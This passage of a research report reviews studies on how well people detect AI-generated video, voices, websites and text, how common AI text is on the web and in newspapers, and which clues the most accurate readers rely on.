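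The students found recent video harder to recognise as fake than older deepfakes. In the same sessions, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other collections, mostly face swaps and animated faces. Their accuracy on real clips was about the same. Because the same people judged all three sets under the same conditions, this is better evidence than any comparison between separate studies that newer generators are more convincing.

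*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had twenty reviewers judge footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They recognised 60.3% of the AI-generated clips and called 22.8% of the real ones AI-generated, a d′ of about 1.0. Nearly 18,000 clips received three judgements each, or about 2,700 per reviewer, so by the end the reviewers had far more practice than ordinary viewers.

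Even with this much practice, they consistently missed some clips. All five reviewers who saw them judged 633 AI-generated clips (about 4% of the total) to be real. There would have been only about 70 such clips if every clip were equally deceptive and the reviewers made mistakes independently.

The next table calculates d′ from the overall rates in each experiment. Undecided answers count as not saying "AI".

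| Experiment | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues, faces, United States | 22% | 26% | −0.11 |
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 39% | 35% | 0.09 |
| Pavão, selected portraits | 52% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Roca and colleagues, mixed images | 63% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Xue and colleagues, everyday video | 62% | 37% | 0.64 |
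| Shykula and colleagues, people speaking | 53% | 24% | 0.77 |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis video | 60% | 23% | 1.01 |

Participants in the recent video experiments scored higher than those in the older surveys, but this doesn't mean the public has improved, because the newer studies often used students or practised reviewers. Their participants were also concentrating on a test, while those in Cooke's study viewed the material at browsing speed.

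### Why scores go out of date

Image generators learn what pictures usually look like, not the rules that the objects in them follow, so early ones could produce a convincing hand with six fingers, a shop sign in meaningless letters, or a reflection that didn't match the room. These were faults of particular models, and developers have greatly reduced them. People who learned to spot fakes by counting fingers may therefore have gained a skill that works only on images from older models.

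Style is also an unreliable clue. Roca and colleagues suggest that people had come to associate AI with over-polished, studio-like pictures because the best-known generators of the time produced them. This would explain why GAN faces, which resemble amateur snapshots, fooled people so often, and why some real photographs were mistaken for AI. The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were right for the worst of them, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan with unusual light and helicopter blades that seem frozen. People who treat polish as a sign of AI will miss generated images that look like casual snapshots and will keep mistaking dramatically lit photographs for AI.

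How often people recognise AI-generated content varies much more between generators than between most groups of people. In Shykula and colleagues' experiment, students recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1. They recognised only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real video. Shykula and colleagues point out that the students called real clips fake at almost exactly the same rate, so the students could not tell these LTX 2.3 clips from real footage.

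Several teams have tested versions of LTX. In 2025, viewers recognised 79% of the animated stills from LTX Video as AI-generated. In 2026, viewers recognised 25% of the LTX 2.3 clips of people speaking. The figure for the LTX clips in the crisis footage was 65%. The models probably improved between the first two tests, but the subject matter also changed from film, history and nature to a person talking. A seated speaker moves very little, which leaves fewer chances for visible mistakes.

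The generators whose clips are hardest to recognise also differ between tests. Liang's reviewers recognised an average of 53% of clips from commercial generators and 69% from open-source ones. Among clips made from text prompts alone, however, Shykula's students recognised an average of 64% from commercial generators and 47% from open-source ones. A statement such as "people can spot 60% of AI video" is therefore incomplete without the generator, the date and the kind of scene.

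Taking longer doesn't reliably help. Pavão found that accuracy rose with viewing time and suggests that careful inspection explains this. But Shykula's students gave correct answers faster than wrong ones, with medians of 6.5 and 8.7 seconds. People probably answer quickly when a fault is obvious and hesitate when there is no fault to find, in which case extra time can't help.

### Sound, language and age

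Voices have sometimes been easier to judge than text. Frank and colleagues had expected images to be the most convincing and text the least, but AI-generated voices were the least convincing. They offer two explanations. First, a news story can be continued in many acceptable ways, while a speech model has to produce a fixed sentence with believable pitch and rhythm, so listeners have more chances to notice something wrong. Second, the language model they used, GPT-3, was far larger than the speech model and was trained on far more data. The second explanation depends on the technology of 2022 and may no longer apply.

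Most of the advantage for voices in that survey came from Germany, where the AI-generated speech sounded noisier and more robotic. American and Chinese listeners performed close to chance. The 62% average for audio in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues is also very uncertain (interval 38% to 83%), so it isn't safe to assume that people will recognise a fake voice. On the telephone, a listener may wonder whose voice it is without considering whether it is artificial. Sarfraz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

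Sound seems to help people tell real video from AI-generated video. Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 clips with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with it and 50.7% without. With sound, viewers can notice faults in the voice as well as the picture. Most of the recent video experiments used clips with the sound removed, so they may underestimate how well people would judge ordinary clips, unless the newest generators produce sound as convincing as their pictures.

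People also did slightly better when they knew the language. Cooke's participants were right about 55.3% of voice recordings in a language they spoke and 52.3% of those in a foreign one. Familiarity with how a language normally sounds could explain this, but the English clips may also have been easier to judge. Only 75 participants spoke a second language fluently, so the known language was nearly always English. The gap was similar for silent video (52.0% against 49.5%), where knowing the language should matter much less.

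Older people did worse in Cooke's experiment, especially when sound was involved, and Cooke and colleagues suggest hearing loss as one reason. The effect was weak, with age explaining only about 4% of the variation between participants. Older adults also did worse on Xue and colleagues' video clips. In Frank's survey, age made little difference except for the German voices, where accuracy fell steadily with age, towards the level of guessing. These results are compatible, because if a fake is so good that young people are guessing, older people can't do much worse.

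### Confidence

Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, found that 71% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated video. They may not be overconfident, since participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own accuracy almost perfectly on average, expecting 61.9% and scoring 62.5%. However, those participants overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points.

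Individual predictions were much less accurate. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck accounts for much of this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the worst judges are unaware of how bad they are. If everybody had the same ability, scores on 18 clips would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably average judges who were unlucky, which they could not have foreseen.

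## How common are AI-generated websites, and can visitors recognise them?

Published estimates of the AI-generated share of the web run from 7% to 74%, mainly because researchers count different things, such as all existing pages, only new pages, or whole websites. Few of them correct for their detectors' mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether visitors can recognise an AI-generated website. The only published test with complete websites seems to be a 2023 commercial survey about the websites' design.

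### Why the estimates differ

Visokay and colleagues based their estimate of 24% on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies much of the public web about once a month. The estimate covers pages of any age and in any language that have at least 500 characters of main text. It excludes pages behind a login, which rules out many of the major social media platforms. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

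AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by the number and importance of the other domains that link to it. On the few hundred top domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. In the lowest tier, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The share was also higher on .com pages (29.5%) than on .edu (6.1%) or .gov pages (5.8%).

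Pew Research Center sampled the same archive in July 2026 and found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Dated pages are probably more likely to be news articles or blog posts, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

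Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found a figure of 35% in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, for websites that were new in mid-2025. The match is partly a coincidence, because their figure covers sites that appeared in a single month, whereas Pew's is an average over late 2022 to July 2026. They also judged each site by the longest paragraph on one archived page and counted AI-assisted text as well as AI-generated text, so a site can count towards their 35% even if people wrote most of it.

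*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers classed a website as AI-dominant if its informational text was mostly AI-generated, and tried to exclude sites where a model had only polished a person's writing. They found that 7.3% of the sites they sampled from 2020 to July 2026 were AI-dominant, rising to 20.9% among those that Common Crawl first archived between January and July 2026.

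| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages, corrected for detector errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages only in English, corrected for detector errors | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | Existing English pages, raw count | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, raw count | July 2026 | 35% |
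| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one paragraph each, raw count | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | AI-dominant share of all sampled English sites, raw count | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | AI-dominant share of newly archived English sites, raw count | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

The highest figures come from looser definitions or narrower samples. A study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, cited by He and Govindan, estimated that 74% of new pages include at least some AI content. Another by the company Graphite, cited by Visokay and colleagues, found that nearly half of the English articles it sampled were mainly AI-generated.

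Most of these differences are easy to explain, but one isn't. For English pages of all ages in the same archive, a month apart, Pew's figure is 10% and that of Visokay and colleagues is 33%. Both used Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. A raw count includes some human pages and misses some AI ones, but anyone who knows the hit rate and false alarm rate can work back to the true share:

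true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this formula, with different error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when hardly any could have been AI-generated, and hit rates on collections of known AI text. In one collection, the detector caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. Pew Research Center reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With these two rates, the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap.

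The rest probably comes from how the two teams prepared the pages and where they set the threshold. Visokay and colleagues scored only the main text and dropped short pages. Pew scored the archive's plain-text copy of each page, which usually includes menus and footers that could dilute signs of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues also flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, which suggests they used a lower threshold and so counted more lightly edited pages. The published figures don't show how much each difference matters. Both teams found that AI text is growing quickly and is far more common on .com pages than on government or university ones.

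Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all relied mainly on detectors from Pangram. Any error those detectors share would affect all three sets of estimates. The finding by He and Govindan that AI text is much more common on new sites provides independent support, because they used a different detector.

### How to classify a whole website

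Detectors often make mistakes on single web pages, which can be short or consist mostly of links and standard notices. He and Govindan therefore judge a site by many of its pages together:

1. Collect pages from the site and extract the main text of each, without menus or recommendations.
2. Discard pages that are not in English, are shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words), are not continuous prose, or share more than half their text with other pages on the site.
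3. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars, a free detector that gives lower scores to text that looks more like a model's output.
4. Sort the 15 scores and reduce them to nine numbers, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile.
5. Feed the nine numbers into a simple classifier, which labels the site AI-dominant or not.

He and Govindan trained the classifier on examples of human and AI-dominant sites. The human examples were 10,000 sites from 2014, before capable language models existed. To make the AI-dominant examples, they took 1,172 of those sites and replaced the main text of each page with text by one of eight models, leaving the layout alone. They also had models polish the existing text of 328 other sites. The classifier labelled at most three of these as AI-dominant in any trial, so it can generally tell AI-generated sites from AI-assisted ones.

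The classifier was much more accurate when it used many pages from each site. With one page per site, it missed 15.2% of AI-dominant sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of human ones. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12%. It matched or beat these figures in nine out of ten trials. Filtering mattered about as much. With 15 pages but only a language filter, the classifier missed 13.7% of AI-dominant sites.

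The strict filter also limits what the results cover. He and Govindan could classify only 117,069 of about 1.3 million sites, because the rest had fewer than 15 suitable pages. A plumber's site with five short pages would not qualify, so the 20.9% applies to sites with a lot of English prose.

The AI-dominant share rose from 2.0% among sites first archived between July and December 2022 to 25.0% among those first archived between January and June 2025, then fell to 20.9% in 2026. He and Govindan suspect that the fall isn't real, because their detector misses text from the newest models. They also warn that the 2026 figure rests on only 2,839 sites, but the sampling error for that many sites is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The detector is therefore the more likely cause, and the true share in 2026 is probably higher than 20.9%.

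### What people meet when they search

Most archived pages get few visitors, so the prevalence of AI-generated sites in an archive is a poor guide to what people see. He and Govindan therefore ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing between February and August 2025, using wikiHow article titles. At least one AI-dominant site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. Both figures are lower bounds, because only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results had enough usable pages to classify. Of the classified sites, 13.6% were AI-dominant.

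The chance that any single result leads to an AI-dominant site is about 7% to 8%, much lower than 43.8%. The 2,470 AI-dominant sites appeared about 6.1 times each, or roughly 15,000 times among up to 200,000 results. Someone who looks up how to do things every week will still come across these sites regularly.

Bing ranked AI-dominant sites only slightly lower than other sites, with a median position of 12 against 11 and an average of 11.7 against 11.2. An earlier pilot, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), also found no significant difference in rank. A high position in Bing's results therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the page. These rankings may still serve users well, because a search engine that ranked pages purely on usefulness would have no reason to push down a good AI-generated page. Neither study tested Google, which may rank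 these sites differently.

AI search tools, which answer questions in prose and cite web pages, also draw on AI-generated sources. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of these tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited pages the researchers could read, a Pangram detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

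These are probably underestimates. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried the detector on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI slop, it failed to flag about 31%, though humans may have written some of those articles. Almost all the AI-generated sources came from sites that the tools seldom cited. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied 24% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text was concentrated on little-known sites.

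### What AI-dominant sites look like

Many AI-dominant sites exist to earn money from people who visit once. In their archive sample, He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of AI-dominant sites and 59.9% of other sites. Yet fewer AI-dominant sites had features for attracting regular readers. Only 3.1% had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and only 2.3% used audience-building tools such as newsletter software, compared with 7.1%.

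The most extreme example is a group of 18 sites whose advertising income all goes to one account. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait and a vague biography. Together the sites have more than 290,000 posts. The smallest has 8,358 and the largest has 26,316, which would take one person 72 years to write at one post a day.

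Shared ownership is fairly common among AI-dominant sites. Among sites whose advertising account He and Govindan could identify, 17.3% of the AI-dominant ones shared the account with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of other sites. Another group of 32 nearly identical blogs carries no advertising. It seems to earn money through links to other sites, whose owners pay to improve their own search rankings.

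AI-dominant sites include content farms, but many belong to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, that use AI to fill out their websites. Others are small hobby blogs with no visible income, on subjects such as bird care, gemstones or board-game rules. These businesses and hobbyists may well have checked the text, which a person running 18 sites with 290,000 posts can't have done.

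An old web address does not guarantee human writing either. Two-thirds of the AI-dominant sites in Bing's results had archived pages from before 2023. Some had been idle, and new owners may have bought them for their names. For example, CGS.org belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites stayed active and switched to AI. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

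To see how common such changes are, He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites. On 14.0% of them, the newer pages looked clearly more AI-generated. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1% of sites showed such a difference, so chance can't explain the result.

Many sites also mix AI-generated and human-written pages. The pilot by He and colleagues found no clear boundary between AI-generated and human-written sites in search results, and many sites fell in between. A visitor who correctly identifies one page as AI-generated therefore can't assume the rest of the site is too.

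### AI text in newspapers

Some AI text appears on established sites with real editors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used a Pangram detector to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 4.0% as a mixture of AI and human writing. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Pangram, but another company's detector agreed with Pangram's on 88% of 1,000 test articles.

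AI text appeared in 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% of articles in smaller ones. It appeared in 27.7% of weather articles but only 4.3% of those about conflict and war. Two newspaper chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%.

The rate of AI use was 31.0% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, and 8.0% for English articles. On the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues found the opposite, with AI text on 32.8% of pages only in English and 17.0% of pages with no English. Both results can be right, because bilingual American newsrooms may use AI to translate or adapt their English stories, which most foreign-language websites have no reason to do. Russell and colleagues checked whether translation alone could make human articles look AI-generated, but in their sample it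 usually hid signs of AI.

Even at reputable newspapers, the detector flagged some articles as containing AI text: 4.5% of recent opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles at *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Outside contributors, including senators and chief executives, wrote many of the flagged pieces.

Readers are rarely told when an article uses AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 articles flagged for AI use and found a disclosure in only seven. They also found made-up claims in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated, about eight times the rate in those labelled human.

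### Do visitors notice?

Researchers have mostly tested people on individual texts or images rather than websites. For example, He and Govindan cite two studies to support their statement that people are unreliable at recognising AI text, and one of these, a survey by Frank and colleagues, didn't include any websites.

*Better than human* (Uceda, 2023) reports a test of complete websites by Sortlist, a company that helps businesses find marketing and design agencies. Sortlist showed 500 European business owners five sites, three built with AI tools and two by people. Participants recognised the AI-built sites 42%, 35% and 57% of the time, and mistook the human-built ones for AI 55% and 52% of the time. Overall, they were right about 45% of the time, with a d′ of about −0.2 (0 is chance level).

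The survey is weak evidence that visitors do worse than chance. The company chose all five sites, and with so few, one unusual design could change the result. The write-up is also careless, as it quotes a figure for Indian business owners but lists no Indian participants. The survey asked whether a site looked like the work of an AI design tool, but a site's design doesn't reveal who wrote its text. A professional designer may build a site full of AI-generated articles, for example. The survey therefore can't show whether visitors recognise websites with mostly AI-generated text.

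*PhishGen* (2026), a study of fake login pages and similar scams, reports that AI-generated imitations of well-known brands' pages didn't necessarily convince people. The finding is also only indirectly relevant, since people can reject a fake bank page because something about it seems wrong, without knowing whether AI made it.

In *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could recognise the kind of text that AI-generated news sites publish. They trained Llama, an early open model from Meta with limited ability in Italian, on 40,000 more Italian news articles, and estimate that this training would cost as little as $100. Then 93 Italian speakers read pairs of passages, each beginning with the start of a news story, and rated how likely it was that a machine had written the second passage. Humans had written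 half of these second passages.

Readers identified 64.2% of passages correctly when the larger version of the trained model had written the AI ones. Before the extra training, they identified 73.7% correctly, partly because the model sometimes switched to English mid-story. The smaller version was easier to recognise both before training (83.2%) and after (69.5%).

These percentages overstate how well one person would do, because Puccetti and colleagues averaged the ratings of five readers for each passage. A group accuracy of 64% would correspond to about 56% for each reader if the five made independent mistakes, and to 64% if they all made the same ones. The readers agreed only moderately, so the true figure is probably between the two. That is similar to the results for other kinds of text, although the model used was already old in 2024.

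### Would reading more pages help?

A visitor who is unsure about one page can read others on the same site, just as DeGenTWeb does. Suppose that each page gives a reader a d′ of 0.25, like the first judge in the example of 400 pages. Averaging impressions over several pages leaves the typical difference between human and AI sites unchanged, but random errors partly cancel out. If the errors on different pages are independent, d′ grows with the square root of the number of pages:

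d′ for 15 pages = 0.25 × √15 ≈ 0.97

For a reader who doesn't lean towards either answer, accuracy would rise from 55% to about 69%.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors on pages from the same site are not independent. A company whose staff write in a stiff, polished style may seem AI-generated on every page, and reading more of its pages only repeats the mistake. If r is the correlation between a reader's errors on any two pages of a site, then:

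d′ for n pages = d′ for one page × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

| Correlation between errors (r) | d′ after 15 pages | Accuracy after 15 pages | Highest possible accuracy with any number of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 69% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 60% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 57% | 57% |

Even a modest correlation between errors on different pages removes most of the benefit of reading more pages. No one seems to have measured this correlation for human readers, but it can be roughly estimated for software from the error rates that He and Govindan report. Their classifier's d′ rose from about 3.5 with one page to 5.2 with 15, a factor of 1.5. Independent errors would have raised it by a factor of 3.9, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. If people's errors were equally correlated, reading 15 pages would raise their accuracy from 55% to only about 57%. The software benefits more in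 practice because it starts from a much higher d′.

Reading more can make people less accurate if they look for the wrong signs, as readers in one of the short-story experiments seem to have done. A visitor with a d′ of −0.25 would be right about 45% of the time after one page and, if their errors on each page were independent, about 31% of the time after 15 pages.

Accuracy of 69% would still not be enough to judge search results reliably. He and Govindan found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify in Bing's results were AI-dominant. If a reader judged all those sites with 69% accuracy, only about a quarter of the ones they identified as AI-dominant would actually be so.

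Few visitors read 15 pages of a site, especially one that makes its money from single visits. Someone checking a site would probably learn more from other kinds of evidence than from reading more of its text. For example, an author page that lists 20,000 articles about eggs is convincing evidence of AI generation, even if each article sounds natural.

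## Which clues do people rely on, and why do some readers do much better?

Most readers judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text by clues that seem reasonable but don't separate the two, or that point the wrong way. A few readers use better clues and are right more than nine times in ten. They tend to write often with AI models, though the best evidence for this comes from only five people and from models released in 2024.

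### Misleading clues

Jakesch and colleagues ran six experiments with 4,600 people before ChatGPT's release. Participants read self-descriptions of the kind people post on dating sites, Airbnb and job sites, and tried to identify the ones written by AI models. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers hardly helped.

Participants also agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, which suggests that they shared some mistaken ideas. To find these ideas, Jakesch and colleagues measured features of each profile and had another 1,300 people mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then compared the features that led participants to answer "AI" with those that AI-generated profiles had.

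| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | A human |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | A human |
| First-person pronouns, family topics | A human | Neither |

Readers made too little use of the clues that worked. Repetitive profiles had 47% higher odds of being AI-generated, but only 8% higher odds of being called AI by a reader. A simple program that used only people's judgments of nonsense and repetition classified 58.8% of profiles correctly, compared with 51.7% for readers. This comparison slightly favours the program, because it pooled the judgments of two or three people per profile.

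The mistakes readers share are also easy to exploit. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles that matched readers' idea of human writing, readers called them human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people.

Readers can also mistake writing they like for human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,634 participants each read five poems by a famous poet, such as Shakespeare or Sylvia Plath, and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. Participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or AI only 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. The five poems they least often judged to be human were all by real poets.

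The researchers think this happens because people who seldom read poetry prefer simple, direct verse but expect AI poems to be bad, so they credit poems they enjoy to a person and mistake difficult ones for AI-written nonsense. The participants may also have believed that AI is poor at rhyme, but 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. Readers of the short stories by Sears and Weisberg seem to have made a similar mistake about quality.

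### Readers who are rarely wrong

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell and colleagues paid nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. The human articles came from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote a counterpart to each one with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers explained every decision, but nobody told them which ones were wrong.

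Five people judged the first batch of 60 articles. The four who seldom or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience to the fifth, and all four did about as well. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers chose the additional four for their background before seeing their scores.

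On that batch, the non-experts recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, a d′ of about 0.1. The five experts recognised 92.7% and had a false alarm rate of 3% or 4%, a d′ of about 3.2. (The paper's table and text differ slightly on the false alarm rates, but the experts' individual scores average 3.3%.)

Only the experts judged the other four batches, for a total of 300 articles. The averages in this table come from their individual scores.

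| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Hit rate of the weakest expert overall | Hit rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known signs of AI | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |

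The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an AI-generated one that they judged to be human-written. Their individual scores would predict one or two such errors if they made mistakes independently. The experts therefore seem to have rarely misjudged the same article, which makes a panel far more reliable than any single member.

One expert failed when the model changed. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and OpenAI's o1-pro often used both. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues collected the experts' clues in a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The same reader then called almost every article human and caught none of the AI ones, while the other four experts still caught between 87% and 100%. The failure was not predictable from this reader's first three batches, which had hit rates of 87% to 100%.

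Five people are also too few to show how common this skill is among people who write with AI. The experts used AI for jobs such as editing and copywriting, so they may already have been unusually careful readers. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026. The nearest recent work, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), tests AI models as judges.

A larger study supports the main finding. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 students and researchers who work on language technology, each in their native language. Across 16 collections of text in nine languages, the participants were right 87.6% of the time on average. Most tests showed a human text and an AI text side by side. For an unbiased reader, 87.6% accuracy on such pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, or about 79% accuracy on single texts.

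The results also varied greatly between collections, many of which had only one judge. Accuracy was 100% on some sets of Arabic, Italian and Russian news, but only about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, where human and AI text differed too little for experience to help. Wang and colleagues point out that tweets are short, and that models are trained on so much Wikipedia text that they imitate it well.

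Knowing the subject of a text seems to help less than knowing how models write. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 45 licensed mental health clinicians couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice on questions sent to newspapers. One likely reason is that people who use chatbots daily read many drafts they know are AI-written, while a clinician reading unlabelled advice doesn't get such examples. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) similarly describes accurate readers as having had some training, possibly informal.

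### What the best readers notice

Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned:

- Vocabulary (53% of explanations): words that models overuse, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament".
- Sentence structure (36%): predictable patterns, such as "not only ... but also" and constant lists of three.
- Grammar and punctuation (25%): text with no errors at all, where a person would often leave a few.
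- Originality (24%): safe writing without surprises or humour.
- Quotations (22%): quoted people who all speak in the same formal voice as the article.
- Clarity (20%): too much explanation, or irrelevant detail.

The experts also noticed formulaic structure in whole articles, especially optimistic but vague endings. Another clue was that the models tended to use words such as "notes" and "explains" where journalists repeatedly write "says". Only one expert noticed that the models kept using the same names for the people in their articles, although "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

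Non-experts looked at some of the same features as the experts but misread them. They treated any rare or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models overuse. Like the readers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, they also expected people to write more correctly than AI. They attributed neutral writing to AI as well, and so mistook many pieces of ordinary journalism for AI writing.

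Wang's annotators noticed that AI texts had less detail than human ones, with fewer names, dates, places and figures, and less of the cultural and religious character of the language. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteers wrote to help editors find undisclosed AI text, offers an explanation. Models tend to produce statements that are likely to fit many subjects, so they often replace an unusual fact with general praise. In the page's example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The same tendency produces the stock ending in which a town or a technology "faces challenges" but has a bright future.

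### Why a clue can work on thousands of pages but fail on one

Pew Research Center counted four well-known signs of AI writing on English web pages published since ChatGPT's release. All four have become more common, but three are still rare enough that a typical page contains only one or none. The last column converts the 2026 rates into averages per 500-word page.

| Feature | Per 10,000 words, early 2023 | Per 10,000 words, early 2026 | Per 500-word page, early 2026 |
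|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes (long dashes) | 5.8 | 11.2 | 0.56 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 | 2.8 |
| AI-typical words | 11.9 | 26.0 | 1.3 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.12 |

The em dash figures give a rough idea of how strongly one dash suggests AI writing. Suppose that people still use 5.8 per 10,000 words and that 35% of these pages are AI-generated or heavily AI-edited, as Pew found. The AI pages would then need about 21 per 10,000 words to produce the 2026 average. A thousand 500-word pages would contain about 290 dashes if people wrote them and about 1,060 if AI did, a difference that would be easy to see.

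The difference is much less useful for judging a single page. If dashes fall at random, about 25% of the human pages and 65% of the AI pages would have at least one. Finding a dash would raise the chance that a page is AI-generated from 35% to about 58%, so a reader who labelled every page with a dash as AI-generated would be wrong about 42% of the time. The list of AI-typical words has the same problem because it includes everyday words such as "key" and "significant". Even at the early 2023 rate, nearly half of all 500-word pages would contain at least one listed word.

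People still accuse others of using AI because of an em dash. *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) traces this rule to recruiters and LinkedIn users in late 2024. It spread further in March 2025, when a podcast picked up a commenter's complaint about the "ChatGPT hyphen" in a fashion brand's advertising. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The sentence containing the dash also followed the "isn't just X, it's Y" pattern, but it was a pun on "history" and "his story", and copywriters used such patterns long before chatbots existed.

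Several different signs together are better evidence than one. According to the Wikipedia page, one or two words typical of AI may be a coincidence, but many of them in an edit made after 2022 are among the strongest signs of AI. Even so, the page advises editors not to rely too much on their own judgement.

### How clues go out of date

The Wikipedia page divides its list of typical words by period, because each generation of models has favoured different ones. It places "delve" and "tapestry" in the GPT-4 period, 2023 to early 2024. ChatGPT's use of "delve" then declined, and fell sharply in 2025. For the GPT-6 models, from mid-2026 onwards, the page lists words including "dependable", "quietly" and "steady", and also notes shorter sentences.

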